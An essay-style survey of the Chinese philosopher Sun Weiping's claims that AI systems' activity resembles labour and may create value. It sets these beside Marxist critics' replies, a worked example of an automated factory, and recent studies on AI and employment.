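# Sun Weiping on the "labour" of intelligent systems and its social consequences

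## Sun Weiping's writings on AI and the Marxist ideas behind them

Sun Weiping (born 1966) is a Chinese philosopher and a professor at the School of Marxism of Shanghai University. He studies what artificial intelligence means for Marxism, especially for its account of work. Since 2020 he has argued that "intelligent systems", his general term for AI software and robots that carry out tasks with some autonomy, can take on labour that people used to do. He also holds that their activity creates value, as human labour does, and that their spread may push many people out of the economy. Other Chinese Marxists reject parts of these views.

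Both sides use terms from Karl Marx, who gave ordinary words such as "labour" and "value" narrow technical meanings. Most of the disagreement makes sense only with those meanings in mind.

### Sun's texts

The earliest relevant text is an article that Sun published in Chinese in the journal *Social Sciences in China* at the end of 2020. The English version, *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (Sun, 2022), describes AI as a technology that reshapes society while becoming "a new external alien force" over people. The abstract gives three reasons for alarm: people become "vassals" of a fast technical system, those he calls the "digital poor" lose their work and what work gave them, and robots blur the line between human and machine.

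In *论数字资本主义时代的消费异化* ("On Alienated Consumption in the Age of Digital Capitalism"), Sun (2022) argues that under private ownership, the pursuits of profit and technical efficiency reinforce each other until recommendation algorithms steer people into buying things they don't really need. Although the article is not mainly about work, Sun explains in it how he reads Marx on alienation.

Two years later he turned to economics. In the abstract of *劳动价值论的反思与新型价值论的构建* ("Rethinking the Labour Theory of Value and Building a New One"), Sun (2024) claims that the activity of intelligent systems has the general traits of value-creating labour, and this is the claim that matters most for a Marxist. One state grant, for a major project on the Marxist philosophy of frontier questions in AI, supported both this article and the one on consumption.

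Sun makes a similar argument about his own field in *基于智能系统的人文学科"研究奇点"及其引申问题* (2024), an article on a "research singularity" in the humanities. He writes that intelligent systems can already do research autonomously "in a certain sense", and that they may one day outdo human scholars.

Sun brought together the two lines of thought, what the systems do and what happens to people, in a lecture at Chongqing University on 17 April 2024. What he said is recorded in a short report by Liu Meirui, Chongqing University's *"Labor" of Intelligent Systems and Its Social Consequences* (2024). According to the report, Sun began by saying that intelligent systems advance by entirely different rules from the evolution of species or the growth of human working capacity. He then discussed the advantages of the systems' labour, with poetry and music as his examples, before turning to unemployment and what schools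 might do about it. The lecture's title puts "labor" in quotation marks, but the report omits them when describing his argument.

### Labour and value

Labour, in Marx, is purposeful activity by which people transform nature and, in doing so, themselves. He Yuchang (2002), an economist at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, illustrates this in *劳动价值论三题* ("Three Topics in the Labour Theory of Value") with a passage from *Capital*, Marx's main work on economics. Marx writes that bees build wax cells that would put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect has one advantage over the best bee because he builds the cell in his head before he builds it in wax. For Marx, this planning makes the work specifically human.

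He Yuchang also repeats the old Marxist thesis that labour was the decisive condition for the change from ape to human. On this view, people develop their abilities by working, so someone who loses the chance to work loses a way to develop them as well as a wage. The concept of labour is also somewhat flexible. He Yuchang traces three historical forms of it, from material production to services and then knowledge work, and describes the theory of value as deepening along with them.

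The things people make for sale have both a use-value and a value. A shirt's use-value is its usefulness in keeping somebody warm, whoever or whatever sewed it. Its value is the labour time that society needs, with average skill and the usual equipment, to make a shirt of that kind. A slow tailor who takes twice as long therefore doesn't produce a shirt with twice the value. Value also differs from price, which moves with supply and demand.

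Zhu Jiefang (2010), in *论价值的社会规定性* ("On the Social Determination of Value"), explains that Marx arrives at value by setting aside the particular kind of work, such as tailoring or baking, and with it the work's usefulness. What remains is the expenditure of human labour power, of nerves and muscles. Marx calls this abstract labour, and value is abstract labour in congealed form. Zhu adds that value is nonetheless a social category, not a physiological one. He also reports that Chinese theorists have long disagreed about where value exists. Some think it exists only where people produce goods for exchange, so a society that gave up the market would still make shirts, but the shirts would have no value. Others think the products of labour have value in every society.

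The labour theory of value holds that living human labour is the only source of new value. Most economists outside the Marxist tradition abandoned such theories in the late nineteenth century and now explain prices by supply and demand. The Marxists who argue with Sun still hold the theory, and Sun himself starts from Marx's version.

### Machines and surplus value

Living labour is the work that people are doing now. Past labour is the work that went into making machines and materials. In Marx's account, a machine gradually passes the value of this past labour on to the product as it wears out, but adds no new value.

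A machinist in a shirt factory, for example, might sew sixteen shirts in an eight-hour day, adding half an hour of her own labour to each. If the cloth, the thread and the wear on her sewing machine add an hour and a half of past labour per shirt, each shirt has a value of two hours. The day's output then has a value of 32 hours, of which 24 are past labour and eight are living labour.

Now the wage. What the factory owner buys from her is labour power, which Xiao Feng, in *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示* ("What the View of Machines in *Capital* Suggests about the Application of AI"), defines in Marx's words as the sum of bodily and mental abilities that a living person uses to produce something useful. Like other commodities, labour power has a value, the labour time behind the food, rent and other goods that keep her able to work. Say that comes to four hours. She has replaced her wage by midday,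 and she sews until evening all the same. The other four hours are surplus value, which the owner keeps. Marx writes the value of the product as

c + v + s = 24 + 4 + 4 = 32,

where c is the past labour in machines and materials, v the value of the wage, and s the surplus value. The ratio s/v, here 100 per cent, is his measure of exploitation. Nobody has cheated the machinist in this example, since she gets the full value of what she sold. Marx's charge is that the arrangement itself yields unpaid labour. Zhao Min and Wang Jinqiu, in *资本主义智能化生产的马克思主义政治经济学分析* ("A Marxist Political Economy Analysis of Intelligent Production under Capitalism"), apply the charge to automated plants as well: the technology changes how firms organise and hire, but owners still take the surplus value that workers produce without paying for it.

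Suppose next that a better sewing machine doubles her output to 32 shirts a day, and that every competing factory soon has one. If the past labour in each shirt stays the same, the total is 48 + 8 = 56 hours, or an hour and three-quarters per shirt. She produces twice as much use-value, but the new value is still eight hours, spread over more shirts. Owners gain from machines because, as the goods that workers live on become cheaper, the paid part of the day shrinks, perhaps from four hours to three, and the unpaid part grows to five. Xiao makes this point from Marx's manuscripts in his 2022 article *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* ("The Capitalization of Digital Technology and the New Alienation of Labour"). By then he was Sun's colleague at Shanghai University.

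The rule that a commodity's value rises with the labour in it and falls as productivity rises has troubled Marxists since well before the present AI boom. Ma Yan and Cheng Enfu (2002), in *马克思"商品价值量与劳动生产率变动规律"新探* ("A New Inquiry into Marx's Law of Commodity Value and Labour Productivity"), concede that it is hard to reconcile with an economy in which productivity and the total value of social wealth increase together. They argue that higher productivity nearly always brings more complex and skilled work, which creates more value. On this account, total value can grow while people remain its only source, but the argument does not apply to a factory with no workers.

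### Alienation

In the article on consumption, Sun uses a dictionary definition of alienation as a social phenomenon in which people's material and mental production, and its products, become an alien power that rules over them. Marx found four forms of alienation in wage labour, all present in the machinist's day, and Sun presents them as a sequence, each deeper than the last.

She is alienated from the product of her work because the shirts she sews belong to the owner. The harder she works, the more he has to sell, and he spends part of the proceeds on the faster machine that will set her pace next year. She is also alienated from the activity itself. A supervisor and a machine determine which seam she sews and how quickly, and she does the work because she has rent to pay. Xiao quotes Marx as saying that people flee such work like the plague as soon as nothing compels them to do it.

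The third form is alienation from what Marx calls species-being, the nature that human beings share. People can plan and make things freely, as an architect does and a bee cannot. The machinist uses this capacity only to stay alive. She never makes the things she might have designed, and may never think of them. Finally, she is alienated from other people, because the owner lives off the hours she works unpaid and the woman at the next machine competes with her for the same job.

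Marx writes in *Capital* that in capitalist production the conditions of labour use the worker, when the worker should use them, and that machines make this reversal a technical fact. For example, a machinist has to keep up with a motor. Xiao stresses that Marx objected to the capitalist use of machines, not to machines themselves. Sun's consumption article is consistent with this in tracing the problem to private ownership, but it also gives technology a "logic" of its own, which tends to discard places and people of no practical use.

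Sun applies his borrowed definition of alienation beyond the factory. Marx's worker felt well only when he was not working, whereas the digital consumer, Sun observes, feels well only while consuming and grows uneasy if she has left her phone at home, so she sees nothing to rebel against. The example of the machinist is also limited because all four forms of alienation, as she suffers them, presuppose that she has a job. Someone replaced by an intelligent system has no product for an owner to take and works no unpaid hours. In the English article, Sun calls on philosophers to "innovate theories of alienation" for the new conditions.

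### Why the question is sensitive for Marxists

The difficulty appears if an AI-run sewing line makes the shirt factory's 32 shirts with nobody in the building. On Marx's terms, c is still 48 if the past labour per shirt is the same as before. That figure already includes the work of the engineers who built the line, which they did elsewhere. But v and s are both zero, so the shirts contain no new value, though they are just as useful.

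If the line does create value, the calculation changes, and so does the theory of exploitation based on it. Surplus value would no longer come only from workers' unpaid hours. Some would come from a machine that is paid no wage and, as far as anyone knows, has no grievance about it. The workers' place in the theory would also change, since Marx expected the working class to end capitalism partly because capital cannot do without workers' labour.

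Wang Shuixing (2021), in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* ("An Examination of AI through Marx's Labour Theory of Value"), argues that accepting that AI can fully replace human labour means denying the labour theory of value, and with it the foundations of classical Marxism. Wang, who teaches at a school of Marxism in Nanchang, gives this as a reason to get the theory of AI right, and lists strengthening Marxist belief among the purposes of doing so.

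In China such a denial would also have political weight. In 2001 Jiang Zemin, then leader of the Communist Party, called for deeper study of labour and value under new conditions in his speech on the party's eightieth anniversary. Cheng Enfu (2001) responded with *科学地认识和发展劳动价值论* ("Understanding and Developing the Labour Theory of Value Scientifically"). He warned that bourgeois economists and politicians see overthrowing this theory as the only way to bring down the logical structure of Marxism and the Communist Party. He was still willing to revise it, and counted the management work of private owners in productive firms as value-creating, a notable concession to capitalists. But he held that science and technology create no value apart from living labour.

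Sun's 2024 abstract goes past that line. He proposes to build on Marx's theory and develop it to keep pace with the times, a safe stock phrase of party theory, but then adds that Marxists might even construct a new theory of value.

His proposal raises two easily confused questions, whether an intelligent system labours and whether it creates value. The first depends on how one interprets Marx's remark that an architect, unlike a bee, plans a structure before building it, and on whether anything in the system corresponds to a plan of its own. The second depends on whether abstract labour has to be human labour. A system might therefore labour without creating value.

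## Do AI systems labour, and do they create value?

### Sun's case

In the Chongqing lecture, Sun argued that intelligent systems develop by rules of their own, then examined their labour under headings that included its domain, attitude and status. Chongqing University's report gives the headings without the arguments. "Attitude" is an odd heading, since a machine that never complains about its work may have no attitude to it.

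Sun presented AI systems as primary agents of cultural production in poetry and music, which treats them as creators rather than as tools that creators use. A welding robot would have been an easier example of a machine doing people's work, but it would have shown less because people already call robots tools.

In the abstract of his 2024 article, Sun first says that human work has long since shifted from mostly physical to mostly mental, and concludes that mental labour is now the main source of the value of commodities. He then makes his claim about the systems' activity, along with a milder claim that the systems can take on certain labour tasks and duties.

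His opponents can accept the part about mental labour without conceding anything. A programmer's work is living labour just as a machinist's is, and Marx allowed for the difference by counting an hour of complex labour as several hours of simple labour. Cheng Meng (2026), of Wuhan University, makes the point against a wider group of revisionists in *劳动力商品化与智能时代的"知识价值论"批判* ("The Commodification of Labour Power and a Critique of the 'Knowledge Theory of Value' in the Intelligent Era"). Cheng Meng argues that they confuse knowledge's bigger role in creating value with a change in where value comes from.

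Sun's revision therefore depends on what he says about the systems, and he chooses his words carefully. He writes of their "activity" (活动) rather than their "labour" (劳动), and he lists "the activity of intelligent systems" among the article's keywords. The quotation marks around "labor" in the lecture's title are consistent with this choice. If they are his own, he is conceding that the word strictly applies only to people, and that the systems do something that resembles labour in some respects.

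If the activity of AI systems merely resembles labour, as Sun concedes, it creates no value under a theory where labour is the only source of value. Sun therefore needs either a wider concept of labour or a theory in which something besides labour creates value. His call for a new theory suggests that he leans towards the second option.

It is easy to confuse three claims: that systems do tasks people used to do, that systems are subjects who labour, and that systems create value. The first doesn't imply the second, since a washing machine does what people once did by hand, but nobody considers it a subject who labours. Nor does labouring imply creating value. A gardener who grows beans for her own use labours in Marx's full sense, but on the usual reading she creates no value, because she doesn't grow them for exchange.

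### What agents can do

There is now very good evidence that AI systems do people's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

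AI agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the work of writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI also said people are still central to AI development, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

This is skilled professional work, so Sun is right about the tasks AI can perform, and his critics hardly dispute it. Wang Shuixing, who holds that AI creates no value, granted in 2021 that it could in theory replace human labour in almost every field. But the score doesn't show whether an agent understood its assignment, or whether the finished code contained new value or only the value passed on from the chips and the electricity. Even if the score reached 100 per cent, Wang could still regard the agents as excellent machines without changing the theory.

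### Whether a system can be a worker

Yuan Wei (2021), who teaches at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, addresses the claim about subjects in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Artificial Intelligence: To Rule or to Serve Humanity?"). He argues that AI does not engage in practice. In Marxism, practice is the conscious activity by which people change the world, and labour is its basic form. Yuan says an AI system lacks purpose, creativity and awareness of what it is doing, and he calls it "machine 2.0".

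Yuan borrows a thought experiment from the American philosopher John Searle to argue that AI systems lack awareness. An English speaker sits locked in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching the characters. The people outside take him for a native speaker, though he doesn't understand Chinese. In the same way, he writes, the program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go without knowing that it was playing.

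On creativity, Yuan held that a system cannot go beyond what its algorithm specifies or invent anything new, but AI systems have since reached results that nobody had reached before. Purpose and awareness are harder to judge from a system's output, as Searle's Chinese room argument is meant to show.

A defender of Sun could still challenge Yuan on the question of purpose. A coding agent often writes out a plan before it edits a file, which looks more like Marx's architect than his bee. Wang answers that people supply both the goal and the data, so the system's "labour" is only part of theirs. But a bricklayer also gets his goal from the client, and a machinist sews what the factory owner tells her to, and Marx counts both as labour. If a goal set by someone else disqualified the agent, it would disqualify most wage workers too.

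Yuan has another argument that doesn't depend on OpenAI's percentages. He says that when people engage in practice, they put their knowledge and ideals into what they make, and the work changes them in turn. They do this because they have needs. AI has none, not even an animal's need to eat, so nothing it makes can matter to it. The weakness is that Yuan also defines practice as the human way of existing, which excludes any machine, whatever it turned out to be like.

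Wang also offers a reductio, asking whether an AI that really was equal to people would marry, go shopping, demand higher wages and unite in revolution. Producers, Wang argues, would not dare to use such a machine. That may be true, but it only shows that the machine would be unwelcome. Sun's revision of value theory doesn't require such a machine either. He could drop the claim that systems are subjects and still hold that their activity creates value, although his talk of "primary agents" suggests that he would rather keep both claims.

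### The people behind the machine

On the question of value, the critics point to the workers behind AI. Wang says that no truly unmanned factory exists, because even though the shop floor may be empty, large numbers of engineers work in the data control centre and the development department. Like any machine, the AI passes its own value on to the products until the owner scraps it, which for software happens when it goes out of date. Wang concludes that any value AI seems to create comes from the workers who develop and use it.

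Wang also discusses a January 2020 ruling in which a Shenzhen court held, for the first time in China, that an AI-generated article counted as a work under copyright law. Tencent had sued another company over the article. In Wang's reading, the court gave the software's owner an exclusive right and implied nothing about who creates value, though some might see the ruling as legal recognition of a machine author.

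Song Xianping (2022), a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, argues in *数据资本的利润来源及其极化效应* ("The Source of Data Capital's Profit and Its Polarising Effects") that users are not among the workers behind data companies. Someone browsing a shopping app is consuming, and the hours she spends there do not affect the value of the data, which remain raw material until somebody works on them.

On this account, machine learning changes how profit is made, but the profit still comes from the surplus labour of the people who do that work. For example, before a program can tell a tumour from an eyeball in a medical scan, people have to mark the tumours in many images. Song reports that data preparation and engineering take up more than 80 per cent of the time in most AI and machine-learning projects. Much of the labelling goes to places where labour is cheap, and Song names "labelling villages"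 in Xinjiang, Henan, Shandong, Hebei and Guizhou.

All this is good evidence that a great deal of living labour goes into AI, but it isn't enough to refute Sun, because the system could still contribute value of its own. The number of people involved can also shrink. Song sees this and asks what would follow if machines replaced complex labour too. Song returns to the architect and answers that machines can compute but cannot give their computations any meaning. Song is now arguing about whether a system can be a subject, rather than about where profit comes from.

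In *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思* ("Rethinking Marx's Labour Theory of Value under the Challenge of AI"), Yu Tianyu (2025), of Jilin University, makes an argument that doesn't depend on how many people work at each site. Yu grants that AI can take over concrete jobs such as tailoring, but argues that the abstract labour that forms value belongs to a whole society of people who exchange what they make, so it doesn't disappear because one plant has no tailors. One might add that a system that writes poems has no place in that exchange, since it neither sells its time nor spends a wage on anyone else's. This is a stronger argument for the critics, because it would hold even if the system turned out to have purposes.

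### An automated factory

A hypothetical factory illustrates how the two accounts differ. It makes 100 units with a total value of 120, made up of 80 for machinery and materials, 20 for wages and 20 of surplus value. The factory then automates fully, so it pays no wages, but machinery and materials now cost 90 per 100 units. Its rivals keep the old method, so the price stays at 120 until they automate too.

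| Per 100 units | Machinery and materials | Wages | Surplus value made on site | Labour contained | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old method | 80 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 120 | 20 |
| One factory automates | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 120 | 30 |
| Every factory automates | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The first owner to automate raises his profit from 20 to 30 without employing any workers. Li Songling (2024), of Hunan University, describes the mechanism in *人工智能社会个别劳动与社会劳动的转换逻辑* ("The Logic of Converting Individual Labour into Social Labour in an AI Society"). With AI, a firm needs far less labour to make its goods than is normal in the industry, but it still sells them at the normal value. Marx called the difference extra surplus value, and Li sees it as capital's incentive to develop and use AI.

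On the standard theory, the 30 must be value that workers created outside the factory. Suppose the industry has ten factories and nine still use the old method. Their goods contain 9 × 120 = 1,080 of labour and the automated factory's contain 90, for a total of 1,170. If the whole output sells for 1,200, buyers pay 30 more than the goods contain, and the automated factory keeps it. If competition instead brings the price down to the industry average of 117 per 100 units, the automated factory makes 27, which equals the combined loss of its nine rivals, who each receive 3 less than their goods contain.

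The rivals have a strong incentive to copy it. When all ten have automated, 100 units contain 90, the price falls to 90 and the profit disappears. Wang quotes Marx's account of this process, in which the social value of the product falls to the individual value of the machine-made goods as machines spread through a branch of production.

Yu's article adds that investors would leave an industry that earned nothing, and as they left, the price would recover until it gave the normal return. If that return is 20 per cent, the 100 units sell for 108. The 18 of profit is again surplus value from workers in other industries. Yu cites Marx's remark that a capitalist who employed no workers would still have an interest in the exploitation of the working class, because his profit would depend on it.

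If the other industries automate as well, this source disappears. Zhao Min and Wang Jinqiu argue that intelligent production keeps eroding the system of value on which capitalism rests, and that capital responds by holding the technology back. Yu argues that if there were no workers anywhere, capital would be selling to itself and production for the market would collapse.

Sun does not work through such an example, so his account of it has to be reconstructed. The most natural reading is that the system itself creates the 30, and 90 + 30 = 120. This reading is attractive because it needs no invisible transfer from workers in other firms. But Sun then has to explain why the extra 30 vanishes once every firm automates, even though each of the ten systems does exactly what the lone system did before.

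He might answer that value per unit always falls when a method becomes common. But when people do the work, a day's labour still adds a day's new value, spread over more goods. Here the same activity goes from adding 30 to adding nothing. He might instead say that the goods are still worth 120 and merely sell for 90. Price would then differ permanently from value across a whole industry, and it is hard to see what the new theory would explain.

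He would also need to explain why a power loom creates no value, since the first mill owner to install one made the same kind of extra profit and lost it in the same way. Yu raises a further problem about exploitation. If the AI creates surplus value, its owner is presumably exploiting it, but the AI is part of his capital, so capital would be exploiting part of itself. Avoiding this problem would mean saying that capital creates value, which Marxists don't want to accept.

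None of this shows that the standard theory is true. The transfer of 30 follows from the premise that only people create value, and it can't be found in firms' accounts. Costs and competition can explain the same prices without labour values. The standard theory does, however, use the same unit, labour time, throughout the table.

### A unit for machine value

Sun's abstract proposes no such unit for the value that systems create. One candidate is running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every workday of a human researcher. The article adds that OpenAI has not shown that this produces 3.1 times the scientific output. Looms also run for hours, so a theory that counted running time would have to include them or explain why it excludes them.

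Value could also be measured by the human time that a system saves. OpenAI sorts assignments by how long a person would need to do them, and a three-hour job could count as three hours of value. But a system that did a thousand such jobs in an afternoon would then create 3,000 hours of value, so value would rise with productivity, as usefulness does. And once people stop doing the job themselves, there is no human time to compare the system's work with.

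*人工智能时代的劳动价值论* ("The Labour Theory of Value in the Age of AI"), a 2024 article, accepts that machine systems "create" value, but traces this to the past labour stored in them and measures the wealth they represent by free time. Sun could borrow this measure only by making people the source of the value again, and the systems' activity would then add no value of its own.

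## Does machine substitution make people "useless"?

### From automation to the digital poor

Sun's argument about unemployment doesn't depend on his new theory of value, because a machine can put somebody out of work whether or not it creates value. In the Chongqing lecture, he started with factories. According to Chongqing University, he said that automation and industrial upgrading will inevitably bring a surge in structural unemployment, the economists' term for a mismatch between people and vacancies. For example, a welder who loses his job may stay out of work while a hospital across town is short of nurses, because he can't do the jobs on offer. Sun then turned to technological unemployment, in which machines take over workers' tasks, and predicted that it would further marginalise ordinary workers.

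In the English abstract of his paper on alienation, Sun argues that the digital poor lose their work and are then excluded from the global economic and social system. He adds that their lives become empty and absurd.

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. The welder might retrain as a nurse. Technological unemployment lasts only if machines take over old tasks faster than new tasks for people appear. Someone without a job may still have a place in society through a pension or a share in the machines. The lecture report uses "inevitably" only for structural unemployment, which is the easiest part to believe.

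Sun's use of "digital poor" also varies. The abstract uses the term for people who lose their work. In the article on consumption, it means people with little spending power or economic value, whom digital networks leave out while connecting the "useful people" of rich countries, cities and wealthy districts. Later in that article, it covers people whose income, age, occupation or education keeps them off online platforms. This would include a retired farmer who has never owned a smartphone, even if no machine replaced him. The argument about unemployment concerns only people whom machines have displaced.

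### Exploited or unneeded

Chongqing University's English report lists the "less exploitable" and the "digitally disenfranchised" among the workers at risk. The latter phrase is presumably another translation of "digital poor". In a list of people in precarious positions, "less exploitable" makes sense only if it means people whom capital has little reason to exploit, though in ordinary English it could also describe workers who are well protected from exploitation.

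The owner of the shirt factory profits from the four unpaid hours the machinist works each day. If she and her colleagues stop work, he loses money, so they can bargain. Once an automated line replaces her, he no longer exploits her, but she can't pressure him by staying at home. Neither Sun's abstract nor the lecture report contains this reasoning, but it would explain why "less exploitable" people are worse off.

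Sun's "new alienation" is new in that it describes displaced workers, who don't make money for anyone. Xiao uses almost the same phrase for several kinds of labour under digital capitalism that do still make money for someone, including emotional labour sold on platforms, unpaid work that people do as consumers, and work under constant surveillance.

Sun complicates this picture in the article on consumption, arguing that capital cannot let consumers rest and lends them money that they must repay with future labour. But lenders expect borrowers to earn a wage. A single firm can dismiss its staff and sell to other firms' staff, but if every firm does this, it is unclear who will buy the goods. Wang Shuixing held in 2021 that workers will remain both society's producers and its consumers.

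### Harari's useless class

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the point about strikes explicitly in *Homo Deus*. Jiang Hongqun, of Guangxi Normal University, sets out Harari's argument in order to attack it in *无产阶级会沦为无用阶级吗？* ("Will the Proletariat Become a Useless Class?", 2018). Harari argues that people could move to mental work as long as machines competed only with their bodies, but will have no other kind of work to move to once algorithms do mental work better too. Workers under threat used to be able to unite, strike and vote as a bloc. People displaced by algorithms would form a huge class with no economic, political or artistic value. Society could afford to keep them alive, and they might pass the time with drugs and computer games.

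Harari's term "useless class" does not appear in the abstract, the article on consumption or the lecture report. Sun's contrast between "useful people" and the digital poor comes close to it. But the people in Harari's useless class might be comfortably fed, whereas Sun's digital poor lack money as well as a function. "Poor" also describes someone's circumstances, which can change, while "useless" sounds like a judgement on the person.

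Jiang accepts a surprising amount of Harari's case, but disputes his view that industrialisation caused no mass unemployment because new jobs replaced old ones. Jiang cites examples from Marx, such as the seventeenth-century riots against ribbon looms, a water-powered shearing machine that unemployed people burnt down, and the English handloom weavers, whose trade took decades to disappear. New jobs may have appeared, but a man trained for one narrow task was worth little outside it. Jiang even says that older machines still needed people for simple operations, while intelligent machines dispense with them altogether. This is very close to Sun's idea of exclusion, and it appeared two years before Sun's original article.

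Jiang puts his hope in class struggle. He cites the 2014 strike in which more than 30,000 taxi and limousine drivers, from London to Milan, protested against Uber, and the American truck drivers' union, with 1.4 million members, which lobbied against self-driving vehicles in 2017. Neither case is evidence that people could resist after employers had stopped needing them. The taxi drivers could cause trouble because passengers still needed them, and their competitors at Uber were human drivers too.

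He concludes that the bourgeoisie will be the useless class. He argues that AI reduces necessary labour to a minimum, which suits a society of free people, while capitalism collapses because it can no longer control its own productive forces. This changes the meaning of "useless", since the owner of a fully automated factory may already do nothing there, yet he lives well because he owns it. A welder who is no longer needed suffers because he has only his labour to sell.

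### Capital or technology

In *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("The Civilising Role of AI and the Paradox of Its Development", 2021), Liu Haijun of Tianjin Normal University accepts that workers can go from jobless to useless, and blames private ownership. He argues that being without a job is no problem in itself if one's income is secure, but under capitalism a worker gets an income only by producing surplus value for someone else. When AI shortens the time needed to make things, the owners keep the free time and the worker loses the wage. He calls the idea that such people have lost all use a false appearance, which arises because work that machines can do no longer has room for people.

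Liu Haijun also repeats Marx's point that unemployed workers, whom Marx called the industrial reserve army, are useful to capital. They compete with those in work, which holds wages down, and firms can hire them in a boom. People who were useless in Harari's sense would remain unwanted even in a boom, because machines would be cheaper and better at everything they could do. Liu Haijun treats this as a continuation of the old process, but a reserve army consists of people whom employers expect to need again.

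Wang Shuixing replies to Sun more directly. In *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"* ("AI and the 'New Confirmation' of Marx's Human Essence", 2022), he cites Sun's 2020 article and dismisses the new alienation as an interlude in humanity's progress. Citing the sociologist Anthony Giddens, he describes the useless class and "absolute unemployment" as counterfactual risks. He argues that people who can invent AI can also invent institutions to govern it, and that capital, not AI, alienates people. In his view, AI is a "new confirmation" of human nature because people show their creative powers by building it, and because it frees them from dull work for tasks that need intuition, taste and imagination.

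This is more an expression of confidence than an argument, since people who could govern AI may still fail to do so. Wang Shuixing also concedes that workers become superfluous under the logic of capital, so his forecast for a capitalist economy is much like Sun's. He expects AI to take most routine jobs and writes that future society will welcome those who are willing and able to create, cooperate and share, but he doesn't explain what will happen to everyone else.

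In his English abstract, Sun writes that AI itself turns into an alien force, and he mentions neither capital nor private ownership. This leaves him open to the charge that he blames technology for what capital does.

The article on consumption is a better guide. In it, Sun pairs the "logic of technology", the drive for efficiency that discards people of no practical use, with a "logic of capital" that turns consumers into tools for profit. He blames both technology and ownership. He says that private ownership magnifies technology's tendency to follow its own rules, but he treats curbing the logic of technology as a separate task from abolishing private property.

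Sun has the stronger argument in this dispute. A publicly owned delivery network that ranks villages by parcels per kilometre might stop serving a mountain hamlet. Nobody would profit from that, but the people there would still lose the service. A public owner could order the network to serve them, and Liu Haijun would rightly see that as an advantage of public ownership. But someone would still have to notice the problem and decide that efficiency wasn't the only goal.

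### What has happened to jobs

Liu Haijun's evidence for mass job losses is mostly forecasts, such as Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk. The Peking University economists Li Lixing and Wang Anqi describe the method behind this estimate in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* ("How Does Progress in AI Affect Inequality?", 2026). For some of the 702 occupations, experts judged whether computers could do the work, and a machine-learning model extended their judgments to the rest. The result measures exposure, meaning what a technology might be able to do, not whether any employer has bought it or dismissed anyone. According to China's 2024 economic census, only about 20 per cent of firms were using AI.

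The most exposed people are also not always the ordinary workers in Sun's lecture. Peking University's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?* (2025), based on a speech by the economist Zhang Dandan, ranks accountants, editors and programmers among the Chinese workers most exposed to language models, and cleaners, porters and dishwashers among the least. Sun's account fits industrial robots better. Li and Wang report that robots mostly replace routine tasks and that low-skilled workers bear more of the harm, though firms that use robots may employ more people overall.

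*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), an American paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is the best-known study of actual employment. It uses payroll records to compare occupations with different levels of AI exposure. According to Li and Wang's summary, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 13 per cent in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers held steady or grew.

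Li and Wang report that Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern in American job advertisements and CVs. Firms that adopted generative AI cut junior hiring markedly after 2023, and the effect was larger for graduates of middle-ranking institutions. In Brazil, de Souza (2025) found that AI reduced the employment of middle- and high-wage office workers but increased that of young, low-skilled production workers. Li and Wang warn that firms which adopt AI tend to be more productive and better managed to begin with, which also affects whom they hire. A drop in junior hiring at such firms therefore does not prove that AI caused it.

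The Chinese evidence that Li and Wang review is mixed. Hu Lianyi and colleagues (2026) combined online job advertisements with patent data to estimate how AI replaces, supports or creates tasks. They credit AI with a net gain of about 1.137 million posts between 2016 and 2021, or 2.6 per cent of new posts on the recruitment platform. But their data end before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan (2026) analysed more than five million advertisements for online part-time work from the months before and after that release. Daily pay in exposed jobs such as translation, writing and design fell by about 19.9 per cent on average. Zhang and Jiang attribute the fall to weaker demand from employers rather than to more applicants. These results raise doubts about Wang Shuixing's view that gig and platform work are among the new forms of freer labour and that creative work will grow.

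Li and Wang also cite evidence that employers use AI to make jobs less secure. When exposure to AI rises by one standard deviation, the share of flexible staff in a firm's demand for labour rises by 1.13 percentage points. Firms can replace some low-paid full-time employees with cheaper flexible workers who use AI. These workers have little bargaining power, but firms still need them, so in Marx's terms they are exploited.

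A study by Yu Hang and colleagues (2026) comes closer to showing exclusion. They examined about 1.62 million matches between applicants and jobs from January 2021 to July 2025. After language models arrived, educational mismatch fell in the occupations exposed to them relative to others, partly because employers raised their requirements for skills and degrees. Li and Wang suggest that this could make it harder for people without those qualifications to enter these occupations. Those people might well find work elsewhere, though.

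### What would show an unneeded class

A hiring gap measures a difference between groups or occupations, not whether the people who miss out find other work. Suppose 300 people in their early twenties would normally find work in exposed jobs in one city, and that number falls by 13 per cent. The gap in exposed jobs is the same whether the 39 people who miss out all find other work within a month or never work again.

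The first question, then, is how many displaced workers find another job, how soon and at what pay. Re-employment rates matter most during a boom, because Marx's reserve army of labour should shrink when firms are hiring. If each new group found it harder to return to work, even in good years, that would be evidence that employers no longer needed them.

The length of time out of work matters too. An unemployment rate of 6 per cent could mean that everyone is out of work for about three weeks a year, or that the same 6 per cent never work. Only the second case resembles a useless class. A count of the unemployed can miss people who have given up looking, so researchers also need to track how many working-age people have a job.

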